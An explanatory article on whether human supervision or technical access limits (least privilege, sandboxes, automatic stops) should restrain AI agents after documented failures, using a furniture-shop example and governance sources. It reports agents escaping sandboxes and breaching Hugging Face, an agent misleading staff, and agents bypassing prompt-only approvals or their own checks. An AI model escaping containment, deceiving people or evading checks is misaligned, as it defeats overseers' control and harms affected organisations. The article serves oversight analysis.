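# Human supervision and technical access limits for AI agents after documented failures

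## What human supervision and technical access limits are

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools or accounts that carries out a task over many steps without an instruction for each. An organisation that uses one can keep it from doing harm mainly by having a person watch over it (human supervision) or by restricting what it can reach and do (technical access limits). The choice between them became a public dispute in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other companies' systems. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes these cases. In the best-known one, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

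Suppose a mail-order furniture shop uses an agent to answer customer e-mail. Technical access limits restrict the agent to reading the customer database and sending e-mail. When a customer asks where her order is, the agent looks it up and drafts a reply. A clerk provides human supervision by reading the draft before sending it. This usually works, but one afternoon the agent attaches the whole week's delivery schedule to a reply, including the names and addresses of 400 other customers. The clerk reads the short, polite message and sends it without opening the attachment.

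*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a simpler version of the same case. Reading a database is harmless in itself, but reading it and then e-mailing an outsider may be a leak, which nobody will find by inspecting either step alone.

### Agent, developer and deployer

The shop is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an agent to work on its own systems or for its customers. The developer is the organisation that trains, tests or supplies the model or agent, in this case a separate AI company. Real supply chains are longer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also lists platform providers, toolmakers and application builders, and one organisation may fill several of these roles. An AI company that tests its own agent on its own computers is both developer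 and deployer, as OpenAI was in July. In the shop's case, only the developer can retrain the model, but the shop decides who gets the password to its database.

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals "with only limited human oversight". That description fits most products on sale, but it makes weak supervision part of the definition, so it would wrongly exclude an agent used by a shop where a clerk reads every message.

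IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how freely the agent can choose how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The furniture shop's agent has a wide action-space, since it can reach every customer record and any e-mail address, but it has fairly little autonomy because a clerk checks each message before it is sent. Technical access limits shrink the action-space, while supervision reduces autonomy without changing the action-space.

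### Three kinds of safeguard

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. The shop can tell the agent never to send one customer's data to another, and the developer can train the model to refuse such messages. Both measures act inside the model, by changing what it is likely to do. Kaptein and colleagues accept that such an instruction makes a violation less likely, but they point out that nothing stops the message if the agent produces it anyway. They are almost as doubtful about the checks that some developers build into the agent's own program, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses them. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often either failure happens.

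Human supervision is any arrangement in which a person approves, watches or stops the agent and that person's decision is what prevents harm. The clerk's button is an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to say yes. IMDA describes a range of supervision in which a person may review every action, approve only critical ones such as deleting a database, or merely observe, with an audit afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends several control points in one workflow: live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval of decisions, and afterwards an audit and the means to undo what the agent did. Undoing is of little use to the furniture shop because it cannot take back the 400 addresses.

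A technical access limit restricts what an agent can reach, do, spend or keep doing. Something outside the model enforces it, regardless of the model's output. The shop could set its database to open only the record of the customer who wrote in. It could set the mail server to send only to the address on that record, without attachments, and to stop after fifty messages a day. These settings follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions it needs for its present task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an everyday example of a breach, in which a calendar assistant needs to see only the meetings of the person who asked but its owner has given it access to everyone's. The credential, meaning the password, key or token that lets its holder into a system, is often the natural place for a limit. A credential that allows reading orders but not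 changing them keeps the agent from altering an order even if the model issues a command to do so. On a larger scale, developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to other systems or the open internet.

Supervision and technical limits are easy to confuse because software usually carries out both. The simplest way to tell them apart is to suppose that the clerk approves the schedule by mistake. If it goes out, the shop was relying on supervision, but if the mail server blocks the attachment despite her approval, the shop had a technical limit.

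Some approval steps are enforced by the system, while others exist only as instructions to the agent. An agent cannot skip a clerk's approval if the mail server holds every message until she presses a button. It can if it has only been told to consult her first, so her supervision then depends on how reliably the model follows instructions. For OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant, IMDA advises deployers to enforce human approval through the system where possible, since approval rules that exist only in the prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'".

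Ordinary access limits switch whole categories of action on or off. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent with permission both to read a database and to send e-mail has everything it needs to leak data. They propose finer rules that take account of what the agent has already done, such as blocking e-mail to outsiders once it has read sensitive records. These rules are still technical limits, but they are harder to write because somebody must first label which records are sensitive.

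### Monitoring that alerts and monitoring that blocks

Automated monitoring means software, or a second AI model, that watches an agent and raises alerts. It counts as supervision if a person must respond to the alert, and as a technical limit if it triggers an automatic stop, a mechanism that halts or blocks the agent without waiting for a person. Suppose the shop installs a program that scans outgoing mail for long lists of addresses. If the program warns the clerk while the message leaves, the shop still depends on her being at her desk and responding. If the program holds the message, it is a technical limit, even if the clerk later looks at the message and releases it.

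Both arrangements appear in accounts of the 2026 incidents. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic has built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works and automatically blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape its test environment. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and its complaint also describes a later episode on 20 September. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but that no automatic stop followed and the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If this unproven allegation is correct, the monitoring worked, but stopping the agent still depended on people.

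A monitor can block an action only if it checks the action beforehand. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish software that checks each proposed action before it runs from software that reads the logs afterwards, which can record actions and send alerts but cannot block them. Deployers cannot always choose between the two. For example, a shop that rents its agent as a service may receive the logs but have no way to add a check before actions run.

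Some designs combine human supervision with technical limits. IMDA recommends that a system refuse an action by default when it cannot reach a human supervisor, so the refusal is automatic but approval still requires a person. A second AI model that can block the first is also a technical limit, since it operates outside the first, but it can misjudge a message, as any model can. IMDA prefers deterministic limits, which treat the same action the same way every time, and advises more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

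### What counts as a documented failure

A documented failure is unsafe behaviour by an agent that is on record and that the developer or deployer knew about or should have known about. Bad work alone does not qualify. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent sold metal cubes below cost and ended the month with a loss. Gardhouse and colleagues call the financial losses trivial but add that the agent misled company staff, which is closer to unsafe behaviour. The furniture shop's agent did behave unsafely when it sent 400 addresses to a stranger, regardless of how well the message answered her question.

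How much an organisation knew about a failure is a separate question. If the clerk finds the schedule in the sent folder and tells her manager, the shop knows. If nobody notices, but three customers complain to an inbox that no one reads, the shop does not know but probably should. The trade press might also report that a rival shop had the same accident with the same agent. That failure is public, but how useful it is as a warning depends on how similar the two shops' models, permissions and types of message are.

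Official warnings tend to be more general than that. On 11 August 2026, after an incident in which an agent took unapproved actions, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. After such a notice, a deployer can hardly claim that the hazard was unknown, but it still has learned nothing about its own agent.

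The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach already depend on these differences. A nonprofit's suit claims that OpenAI actually knew hundreds of its agents were running amok (reported in Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a claim about what OpenAI should have expected (quoted in Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He didn't say when they identified it, which matters because only what OpenAI knew or could have known before July could have guided its precautions that month.

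### Three senses of "required"

Saying that the shop is required to restrict its agent may mean that a statute or a court order obliges it to. The most prominent such statute is the European Union's AI Act. Most agents are AI systems under the Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but most of its substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in the administration of justice or in deciding who gets access to education. European legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. These duties are unlikely to apply to an agent that answers questions about tables. A court order binds only the parties to a case, so the injunction that California seeks would bind OpenAI but not the furniture shop.

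The speaker may instead mean that reasonable care requires it. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The duty doesn't list those precautions, so a court decides afterwards what a sensible organisation in the same position would have done, giving heavy weight to what the organisation knew. A shop that leaves its agent's permissions unchanged after the first leaked schedule is therefore in a worse legal position than one that has never had a leak.

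The requirement may instead come from the company's own policy, like the shop's rule that a clerk reads every message. The International Bar Association reports that after the July incidents, OpenAI announced stricter requirements and more isolated sandboxes, and Anthropic paused training. A company can usually relax its own rules, but its public statements about safety can still have legal consequences. California accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers and the public, as well as of testing without adequate safeguards.

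Official guidance is not a requirement in any of these senses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, but a deployer that ignores this advice does not break a statute just by doing so. A court might still consult the guidance when deciding what care was reasonable, and a company might adopt it as policy.

### The views in dispute

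One view is that human supervision can be enough, even after a failure, if the supervisor sees what matters and has the time and power to stop the agent. The opposing view is that an organisation that knows its agent has acted unsafely must also restrict the agent technically. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions if it behaves unexpectedly, which lends some support to the second view.

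Others would let the safeguard vary with the agent and the task. Dayos, an automation company, does this with its internal IT requests, according to IMDA. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30 per cent. It does not act on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

Dayos's treatment of that last group is close to the most restrictive view, which is that deployers should withhold some agents until either supervision or technical limits can be shown to work. Mondaq's opinion article *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that the most advanced agents already exceed people's capacity to oversee them, and calls for similar caution. Its author used to recommend a human in the loop and a kill switch, but now considers that advice impossible to follow in the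 situations that most need it.

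## The case that human supervision can be enough

The case for human supervision is that, even if supervisors make mistakes, an organisation can improve supervision after a failure without reducing what the agent can access. It can do this by giving the supervisor better information, more time or a more reliable way to say no. On this view, the furniture shop should respond to its leak by changing how the clerk reviews messages, and it could leave the agent's access to the customer database as it was.

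### How supervision prevents harm

A supervisor prevents harm only if several steps succeed in order. First, the agent proposes or takes an action, such as attaching the delivery schedule to a reply. Evidence of the action must reach the clerk, and she must understand what it would do. She then needs the authority and time to refuse. Finally, her refusal must take effect, which at the shop means the mail server discards the message.

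Most of this sequence worked on the day of the shop's accident. The message waited for the clerk's approval, she had the authority to reject it, and the reject button worked. But her screen showed only a short reply and a file name, so she approved the message without knowing that it would disclose 400 addresses. Someone who favours supervision would change the screen to open every attachment and show how many customers it names.

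*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an evaluation of oversight should measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes and how well the system recovers. Having an approval button is not evidence of any of these. The paper adds that supervisors need meaningful alternatives. If the clerk can only send the reply or leave the customer without an answer, she will probably send it, so she also needs to be able to correct it or pass it to a colleague.

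### Where the supervisor stands

Designers of human supervision often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the benefits and drawbacks of each role.

Approval before each action gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp when they have too much to approve. *Data Governance* considers it impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which is about testing agents, finds full human review valuable for sensitive decisions but expensive, slow and inconsistent when reviewers must cover every transcript and tool call. At the furniture shop, approving each action is feasible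 only while the clerk has few enough messages to read them properly.

A deployer can instead require approval only at chosen points. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of a user who lets the model Claude read her calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. For longer jobs, Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, partly because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. The agent shows its whole plan at the start, and the user can edit it before approving it and can still interrupt the work later. The drawback, as *World-Acting Systems* points out, is that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The shop's clerk might well have approved a plan to "look up the order and reply with the delivery schedule", because it sounds harmless to anyone who hasn't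 opened the file.

Live watching lets the agent work without waiting for approval while a person follows its work and can stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors review students' conversations with an AI, uses Baum and Laux's distinction between approving and watching. An approver is part of the process, which produces nothing without her, whereas a watcher stands outside it and can only correct it. The work therefore continues even when the watcher is away. *Data Governance* notes that a watcher also needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Otherwise she will either interrupt a lot of legitimate work or learn to ignore the alerts.

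Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is the easiest form of supervision to extend to many agents, but the reviewer learns of individual harms late. The reviewer needs a record of what the agent did, and review works best when someone can undo the result. If the agent enters the wrong number of chairs in the stock list on Monday, a clerk who finds the error on Friday can usually correct it easily.

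*Data Governance* recommends combining these forms according to the stakes. The shop might have a clerk approve every refund above £200 and watch ordinary replies as they go out, while the manager reviews a sample of both each month.

### Why rely on people

People can judge circumstances that no rule covers. In January 2026 FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, noted that agents lack human judgment and tacit knowledge, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). Suppose a customer has separated from her husband and told the clerk by telephone that he must not learn her new address, but the e-mail address on her record is one the couple still share. A rule that permits replies only to the e-mail address on record would allow a reply that contains her new home address. The clerk would know to stop it, but only if she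 remembered the call or saw a note of it.

A named person can also answer for the result, which software cannot do. IMDA makes meaningful human accountability one of the four parts of its framework and warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when several organisations build and run an agent. Accountability gives the supervisor a reason to look carefully and the customer someone to ask for an explanation. Accountability alone does not prevent a leak, and it is unfair to hold a clerk accountable if she never received the information she needed.

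Supervision may be quicker to change than a technical restriction. On the morning after the leak, the manager can tell the clerks to look for other customers' names in every message, even if nobody yet knows how to program the mail server to check for them. Some restrictions are also quick to apply, however, and switching off attachments altogether might take a minute. Human reviewers have the greatest advantage when a bad action closely resembles a good one and no simple rule separates them.

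Tight limits can also remove the usefulness that companies buy agents for. If the shop blocks all attachments, the agent can no longer send invoices or assembly instructions, and the clerks have to go back to sending them. But a shop that checks every step also loses much of the benefit. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agentic systems partly by their ability to work with "limited direct supervision". The argument from usefulness therefore favours requiring approval at a few well-chosen points over requiring it for everything.

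An agent can become more capable without being supervised less. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can choose how much autonomy to give an agent with a given set of capabilities. For example, the developer of a shop's agent could make it better at writing replies and still have a clerk decide whether to send them.

Finally, an organisation can respond to a failure with better alerts, training and staffing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a division of labour in which decision-makers set up a process for escalating problems, product teams monitor the agent and teach people to use it properly, and the employees who work with its output report what goes wrong. IMDA suggests monitoring the supervisors as well, by recording how often they override the agent and how long they take to respond. If a clerk approves 200 messages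 in a row within two seconds each, her manager has reason to doubt that she is reading them. The argument depends on how well reviewers perform after such improvements, which is an empirical question.

### Who holds this view, and in what form

The most prominent endorsement of human supervision comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the outcome of an AI safety meeting that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including AI developers, academics and staff of government safety institutes. The consensus's companion report on agents acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so it calls for structured human decisions at defined points. Deployers choose these points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. The report says developers should build agents that can pause at these points, and that deployers can relax the approvals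 as an agent proves reliable, giving it "earned" autonomy.

If good performance justifies fewer approvals, a documented failure should justify bringing some of them back. The furniture shop could return to having a clerk check every attachment until the agent has handled several thousand without another leak. But the Consensus does not offer this as a substitute for technical limits. Its companion report lists ten principles, with least privilege first and human oversight last.

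*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar progression in four stages. In the first, the agent advises and people make all the decisions. In the second, people and the agent plan and carry out the work together. In the third, the agent carries out restricted tasks alone under human review, and in the fourth it works more independently within a set policy. Monitoring and the means to undo the agent's actions remain in place throughout. The paper uses an agent that answers customer e-mail, much like the shop's, as an illustration, not as a test of whether the framework prevents harm.

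Practitioners seem to expect the same development. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants said that having a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to shift gradually towards watching. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. A participant from defence surveillance described an exception, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however well the technology performs.

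A good record is weaker evidence than this progression suggests if dangerous cases are rare. The shop's agent might answer 5,000 customers correctly before it sends one of them the delivery schedule. The manager would learn a lot about ordinary replies from those successes, but very little about how the agent handles unusual attachments. She would learn more by testing it with files it should not send.

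*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) surveys 85 security research papers and compares six kinds of defence. It gives human authorisation its highest rating for effectiveness, "very high", and rates sandboxes and other runtime controls "high". But it rates the scalability of human authorisation "low" and the human labour it requires high. According to the survey, authorisation also depends on the person noticing subtle changes in the agent's reasoning, which isn't always possible. These ratings are verbal grades, not measured failure rates. The survey also concerns attacks on agents, so it offers only indirect evidence about agents that do something harmful without an attacker.

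### Managing agents like employees

Some lawyers defend supervision by comparing agents to staff. Gesser, Patterson and colleagues observe in *Regulators Should Treat AI Like Employees to Avoid Stifling Innovation* that almost any employee could do serious damage, yet companies do not investigate every recruit for months. They check a résumé, hold an interview or two, and then train, monitor and review the person at work. They reserve lengthy vetting for the few jobs in which a mistake would be very harmful. The lawyers want regulators to treat AI the same way, because a company may run hundreds or thousands of models and most pose little risk.

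The comparison is appealing in the shop's case. If a temporary worker had sent out the delivery schedule, the manager would probably have explained the mistake and checked his messages for a few weeks, but let him keep his e-mail account. However, Gesser and colleagues wrote while the EU AI Act was still a draft, and they wrote about AI applications in general, including spam filters and hiring tools. An agent with its own credentials may also answer hundreds of customers in an hour, far more than a temporary worker could.

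In a later article for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues apply the analogy directly to agents and rely less on supervision. They distinguish between what a company's systems let an agent do and what the company has authorised it to do, and they advise companies to back up written instructions with permissions, approval steps, monitoring and restricted access. They also say companies should have corrective measures ready for an agent that exceeds its authority, such as restricting its permissions, retraining it, suspending it or retiring it. This version of the employee analogy supports technical limits after a failure as well as closer supervision.

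Others reject the comparison with employees. JPMorgan Chase, in a document published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, advises firms not to frame agents as "synthetic employees" and to concentrate on tracing each action to its source, establishing who is accountable and matching oversight to risk. GRC Report, a publication on corporate governance and compliance, objects that an agent cannot be a responsible party, and says that an organisation chart listing one as an employee shows where management hopes responsibility will fall. It advises firms to govern an agent that depends on an outside vendor as third-party software, with checks on the supplier, protective contracts and continued monitoring. Neither objection counts against human supervision. A clerk can still read the shop's messages, provided that everyone knows that she and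 her manager, not the agent, are answerable for them.

### Where supervision alone is most plausible

Very few people think supervision alone is enough for every agent, and none of the works discussed here argues that it is. IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale" and advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. Medeiros, Roosa and Tang (2026), writing for the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, go further, criticising attempts to control an agent's behaviour after deployment as "Band-Aid" measures and calling for operational limits to be built into the design.

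Human supervision is more likely to be enough when the work is slow, reversible and low in volume. Suppose the furniture shop has a second agent that drafts ten catalogue descriptions a day, and a clerk must approve each one before it goes on the website. One day the clerk notices a supplier's confidential price in a draft. The manager could reasonably tell her to check every draft for prices. She has time to read ten descriptions, and if she misses a price, the shop can take it off the website, although a competitor may have seen it by then.

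This example favours supervision partly because the second agent's access is already technically limited. It can write drafts, but it cannot publish them or e-mail anyone. There is more disagreement about agents like the one that answers customers, which needs broad access to be useful and whose mistakes are hard to reverse.

### What the case depends on

Supervision can only be enough if the supervisor is alerted in time. At the shop, the alert must arrive before the message is sent, because even a minute later would be too late for the 400 customers. For the stock list, an alert on Friday may be early enough. The time available depends on how soon an action causes irreversible harm, so a deployer cannot set one response time for everything an agent does.

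The supervisor must also understand what she is approving. This is particularly difficult when she is the agent's user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that the supervisor is often the user, because many agents ask the user for approval as they work. Someone who uses an agent to save time then has to spend that time checking it, perhaps in a field she doesn't know well. If the shop's manager asks an agent to rewrite the website's code, for example, he may be able to judge how the page looks but not whether the new code exposes customer records.

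Finally, a refusal must halt the present action and any others the agent has already started, including those it has passed to other agents. If the clerk presses "stop" after noticing one bad reply, but fifty more are waiting in the mail server, the shop needs a control that holds those too.

A documented failure that caused harm is evidence that at least one of these conditions was missing. The furniture shop can therefore rely on supervision again only if it finds out which condition was missing and can show that it has fixed the problem. Adding staff, for example, would not have helped the clerk, because her screen did not show her the addresses.

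## The case that a known failure calls for technical access limits

People who favour technical limits object that the furniture shop may need weeks to find out why its supervision failed, and that meanwhile the agent can still open every customer's record. If a setting had limited the agent to the record of the customer who wrote in, the 400 addresses would have stayed out of the reply even with no clerk checking it. On this view, an organisation that knows of such a failure should remove the agent's opportunity to repeat it, whether or not it also improves the clerk's screen.

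### How access limits work

Suppose a customer asks to move her delivery from Thursday to Friday. The agent has to read her order, change one date and send her a confirmation. Access limits can apply at each step, starting with the account the agent uses.

If a shop lets an agent log in as a clerk, which is the quickest way to set one up, the agent can open whatever the clerk can, perhaps including the payroll. Microsoft, which sells software for managing such accounts, recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. The shop can then give the agent's account access only to orders, so the agent can't open the payroll, day or night. The shop can also shut the agent out without locking out the clerk.

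A separate account is only as safe as its permissions. To apply least privilege, Microsoft advises building permissions around small tasks, such as drafting a support ticket. Each permission should specify which systems and data it covers and whether the agent may read, change or export them. Microsoft also describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent broad read access because its job is only to find problems. When the job expands to fixing them, the team grants more access than the new job needs because redesigning the permissions would take longer.

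Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. When the customer's message arrives, the shop's system could issue a credential that opens her order for ten minutes. After that, neither the agent nor anyone who had stolen the credential could use it. In Microsoft's version, the agent keeps a permanent identity with minimal permissions, receives extra permissions for a single job and loses them automatically when the job ends. A credential for one order would have prevented the shop's leak because it would not have opened the week's delivery schedule.

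Next, the agent sends the database a request to change the date. Such a request to another piece of software is a tool call, and a separate program can check it against a written policy before it runs. The policy might allow a new date on this order but not a new price. The program would then discard any request to change the price, whatever reasoning the model gave for it. Microsoft recommends listing the permitted tools and repeating the check in every downstream system, so that one faulty program at the start doesn't leave all the others unprotected.

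An agent that can write and run its own code may not need the tools on the list. Network restrictions partly address this by letting the agent's computer connect only to named addresses, in this case the order database and the mail server. The agent then cannot upload the customer list to a file-sharing site or log in to another company's system, even with a valid password. It can still send data out by e-mail, which the shop has to allow, so the mail server needs its own rules.

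The shop should also separate test systems from live ones. It can test a new version of the agent on a copy of the database filled with invented customers, and give the agent no credentials for the real one. If the agent e-mails the entire schedule during a test, it won't expose any real addresses. The separation fails if someone copies a live password into the test system to save time.

Caps on time, spending and the number of actions limit the total damage, though they do not prevent the first bad action. Suppose the agent may refund at most £200 a day, and on a Friday evening it starts refunding every customer. By Monday morning the shop has lost £600, but without the cap it might have lost most of the money in its account. A cap on the number of messages would not have stopped the leak, which took only one e-mail.

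The shop needs technical limits on actions that do serious harm the first time. It can remove the delete command from the agent's tools, or have the database keep deleted orders for thirty days. Microsoft would require further approval for deleting data, exporting it or changing permissions. If the system enforces that requirement, a request made when nobody is at work has to wait.

Finally, an automatic stop ends the agent's work when a trigger fires, such as three blocked requests within a minute. Microsoft advises organisations to build and rehearse a fast shutdown that cancels the agent's credentials, which also cuts off any programs the agent has started with them. An automatic stop works just as well outside working hours. However, it responds only to triggers that somebody thought of in advance, so an ordinary-looking reply with the wrong attachment would probably not set it off.

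### The argument from a known failure

All of these limits cost something to set up, and agents have got out of environments built to hold them, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach. The argument for adding them after a failure has three factual premises and a fourth about what is reasonable:

1. The failure shows that the agent can behave this way again.
2. Human supervision did not stop it, or stopped it too late.
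3. A feasible technical limit would remove the opportunity.
4. It is unreasonable to leave a known danger to a safeguard that has already failed against it when a feasible limit would remove the opportunity.

If all four are true, relying on supervision alone again is unreasonable.

An opponent can deny the first premise by saying that the failure had a one-off cause. Perhaps someone mistakenly saved the delivery schedule under the customer's name that afternoon, and the shop has since renamed the file. If that is the whole explanation, there is little left to guard against. But organisations often settle on a cause too early, and an agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task, so a week without another leak is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

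The second premise is hard to deny once 400 addresses have reached a stranger, but it doesn't hold for every documented failure. The clerk who found a supplier's confidential price in a catalogue draft removed it before publication. Supervision worked in that case, so the argument gives the shop no reason to restrict the catalogue agent further.

Whether a limit is feasible depends on the agent's job. An agent that answers one customer at a time rarely needs anyone else's record. An agent that plans delivery routes needs every address on the day's list, so the shop has to provide those, but it can deny the agent access to e-mail. The third premise is weakest for an agent that needs both the addresses and e-mail, for instance to tell forty customers that the van is late. A limit on that agent would have to check what each message contains, and the check can make mistakes.

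The last objection challenges the fourth premise by claiming that better supervision would be enough. Whether it would depends on the share of errors the supervisor catches. To use invented figures, suppose the agent sends 50,000 messages a year and attaches the wrong file to one in 5,000, or ten a year. A clerk who catches nine out of ten of these errors lets one leak through each year. If a better screen helps her catch 99 out of 100, the shop can expect one leak in ten years. A technical limit that blocks 99 out of 100 would do equally well on its own.

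On these figures the opponent is right. Supporters of the limit can reply that supervision will catch fewer errors on busy days, or when a new colleague replaces the clerk, while the limit works the same way every day. The shop can also keep the original clerk and add the limit, and it can then expect one leak in a hundred years, provided that the two do not tend to miss the same files. It is hard to justify leaving out a cheap limit, but the argument does not settle whether to add an expensive one, because the shop has to compare its cost with the cost of better supervision.

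Even when the argument succeeds, it supports only a limit that addresses the known failure. It does not justify restricting everything the agent does or dismissing the clerk. Its conclusion is about reasonable care, not statute or company policy.

### The hierarchy of controls

Engineers have a general reason to prefer the limit even when nobody knows the figures. They rank safety measures in a hierarchy of controls. The best is to remove the hazard or replace it with something less dangerous. If that is impossible, they put a guard between the hazard and the people it could hurt. They rely on instructions, training and vigilance only for the danger that remains, and on protective equipment such as gloves last of all.

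The furniture shop has a circular saw in its workshop. It could buy its boards ready cut and get rid of the saw, fit a guard over the blade, or put up a sign telling people to be careful. Getting rid of the saw keeps people safe from it without their having to remember anything, whereas the sign works only if everyone obeys it every time.

Denying the e-mail agent access to the delivery schedule removes the hazard, and a mail server that blocks attachments is a guard. The clerk's attention ranks low, alongside the instruction telling the agent not to send one customer's data to another. The clerk is still useful, because engineers add the lower measures to the higher ones. The ranking can't be used to decide how much safety is worth, since the surest way to remove the hazard is to have no agent. Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts measures for high-risk systems in a similar order.

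### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the standard example of what can happen when a manufacturer leaves out safety guards. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

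AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which prevent the beam from firing in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

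The Therac-20 later turned out to have the same software error that had caused two of the overdoses, both at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. It had injured nobody because its interlocks contained the effects. Such a close comparison is rare in accident records, although the two machines also differed in other ways.

An operator supervised each treatment from a console but had no way to detect an overdose. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's sensors, which then reported a low dose. When the first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, said the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot check software without some way to detect its errors. The shop's clerk was in a similar position.

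AECL's response to the accidents comes closest to the argument from a known failure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It altered the switch and claimed that the machine was now 100,000 times safer. On 8 November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed, in Yakima, Washington, that December, in Tyler in March and April 1986, and in Yakima again in January 1987. Between the two Yakima overdoses, AECL told the clinic there that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred.

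The Tyler accidents exposed one software error, and the second Yakima accident involved another. By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that software alone could not keep the machine safe. In February 1987 it called for a hardware interlock that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the correct position. It also asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment until the changes were complete. The changes included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation.

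AECL in effect denied the first premise twice, when it treated the switch, and later one software error, as the whole problem. Leveson and Turner observe that fixing each software flaw as it came up did not make the machine safe. They also warn against blaming an accident on a single cause, and they criticize AECL for, among other things, failing to investigate early reports properly. The missing interlocks were therefore only part of what went wrong, but they were the safeguard that would have worked even while AECL was mistaken about the cause.

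The comparison with AI agents fails in some important respects. An interlock prevents a physical state that instruments can measure and that no patient needs. The furniture shop has no instrument to measure whether an address belongs in an e-mail, and many of its e-mails need to include an address. An agent may also try another way to reach its goal when something blocks it, which the Therac-25's software did not do.

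The Therac-20's interlocks were also separate from its software, while most limits on agents are software. This difference has narrowed in other industries. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. In both settings, the limit should not fail for the same reason as the system it restrains. A policy check that relies on the agent's own model to judge whether a message is safe would not meet this requirement.

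### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

Share trading offers a closer comparison, because software enforces its limits and the law requires them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Some brokers had let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any check, so a broker might not know about trades it was legally responsible for. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as apparent mistakes, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 when the customer meant 2,000 shares at $2.

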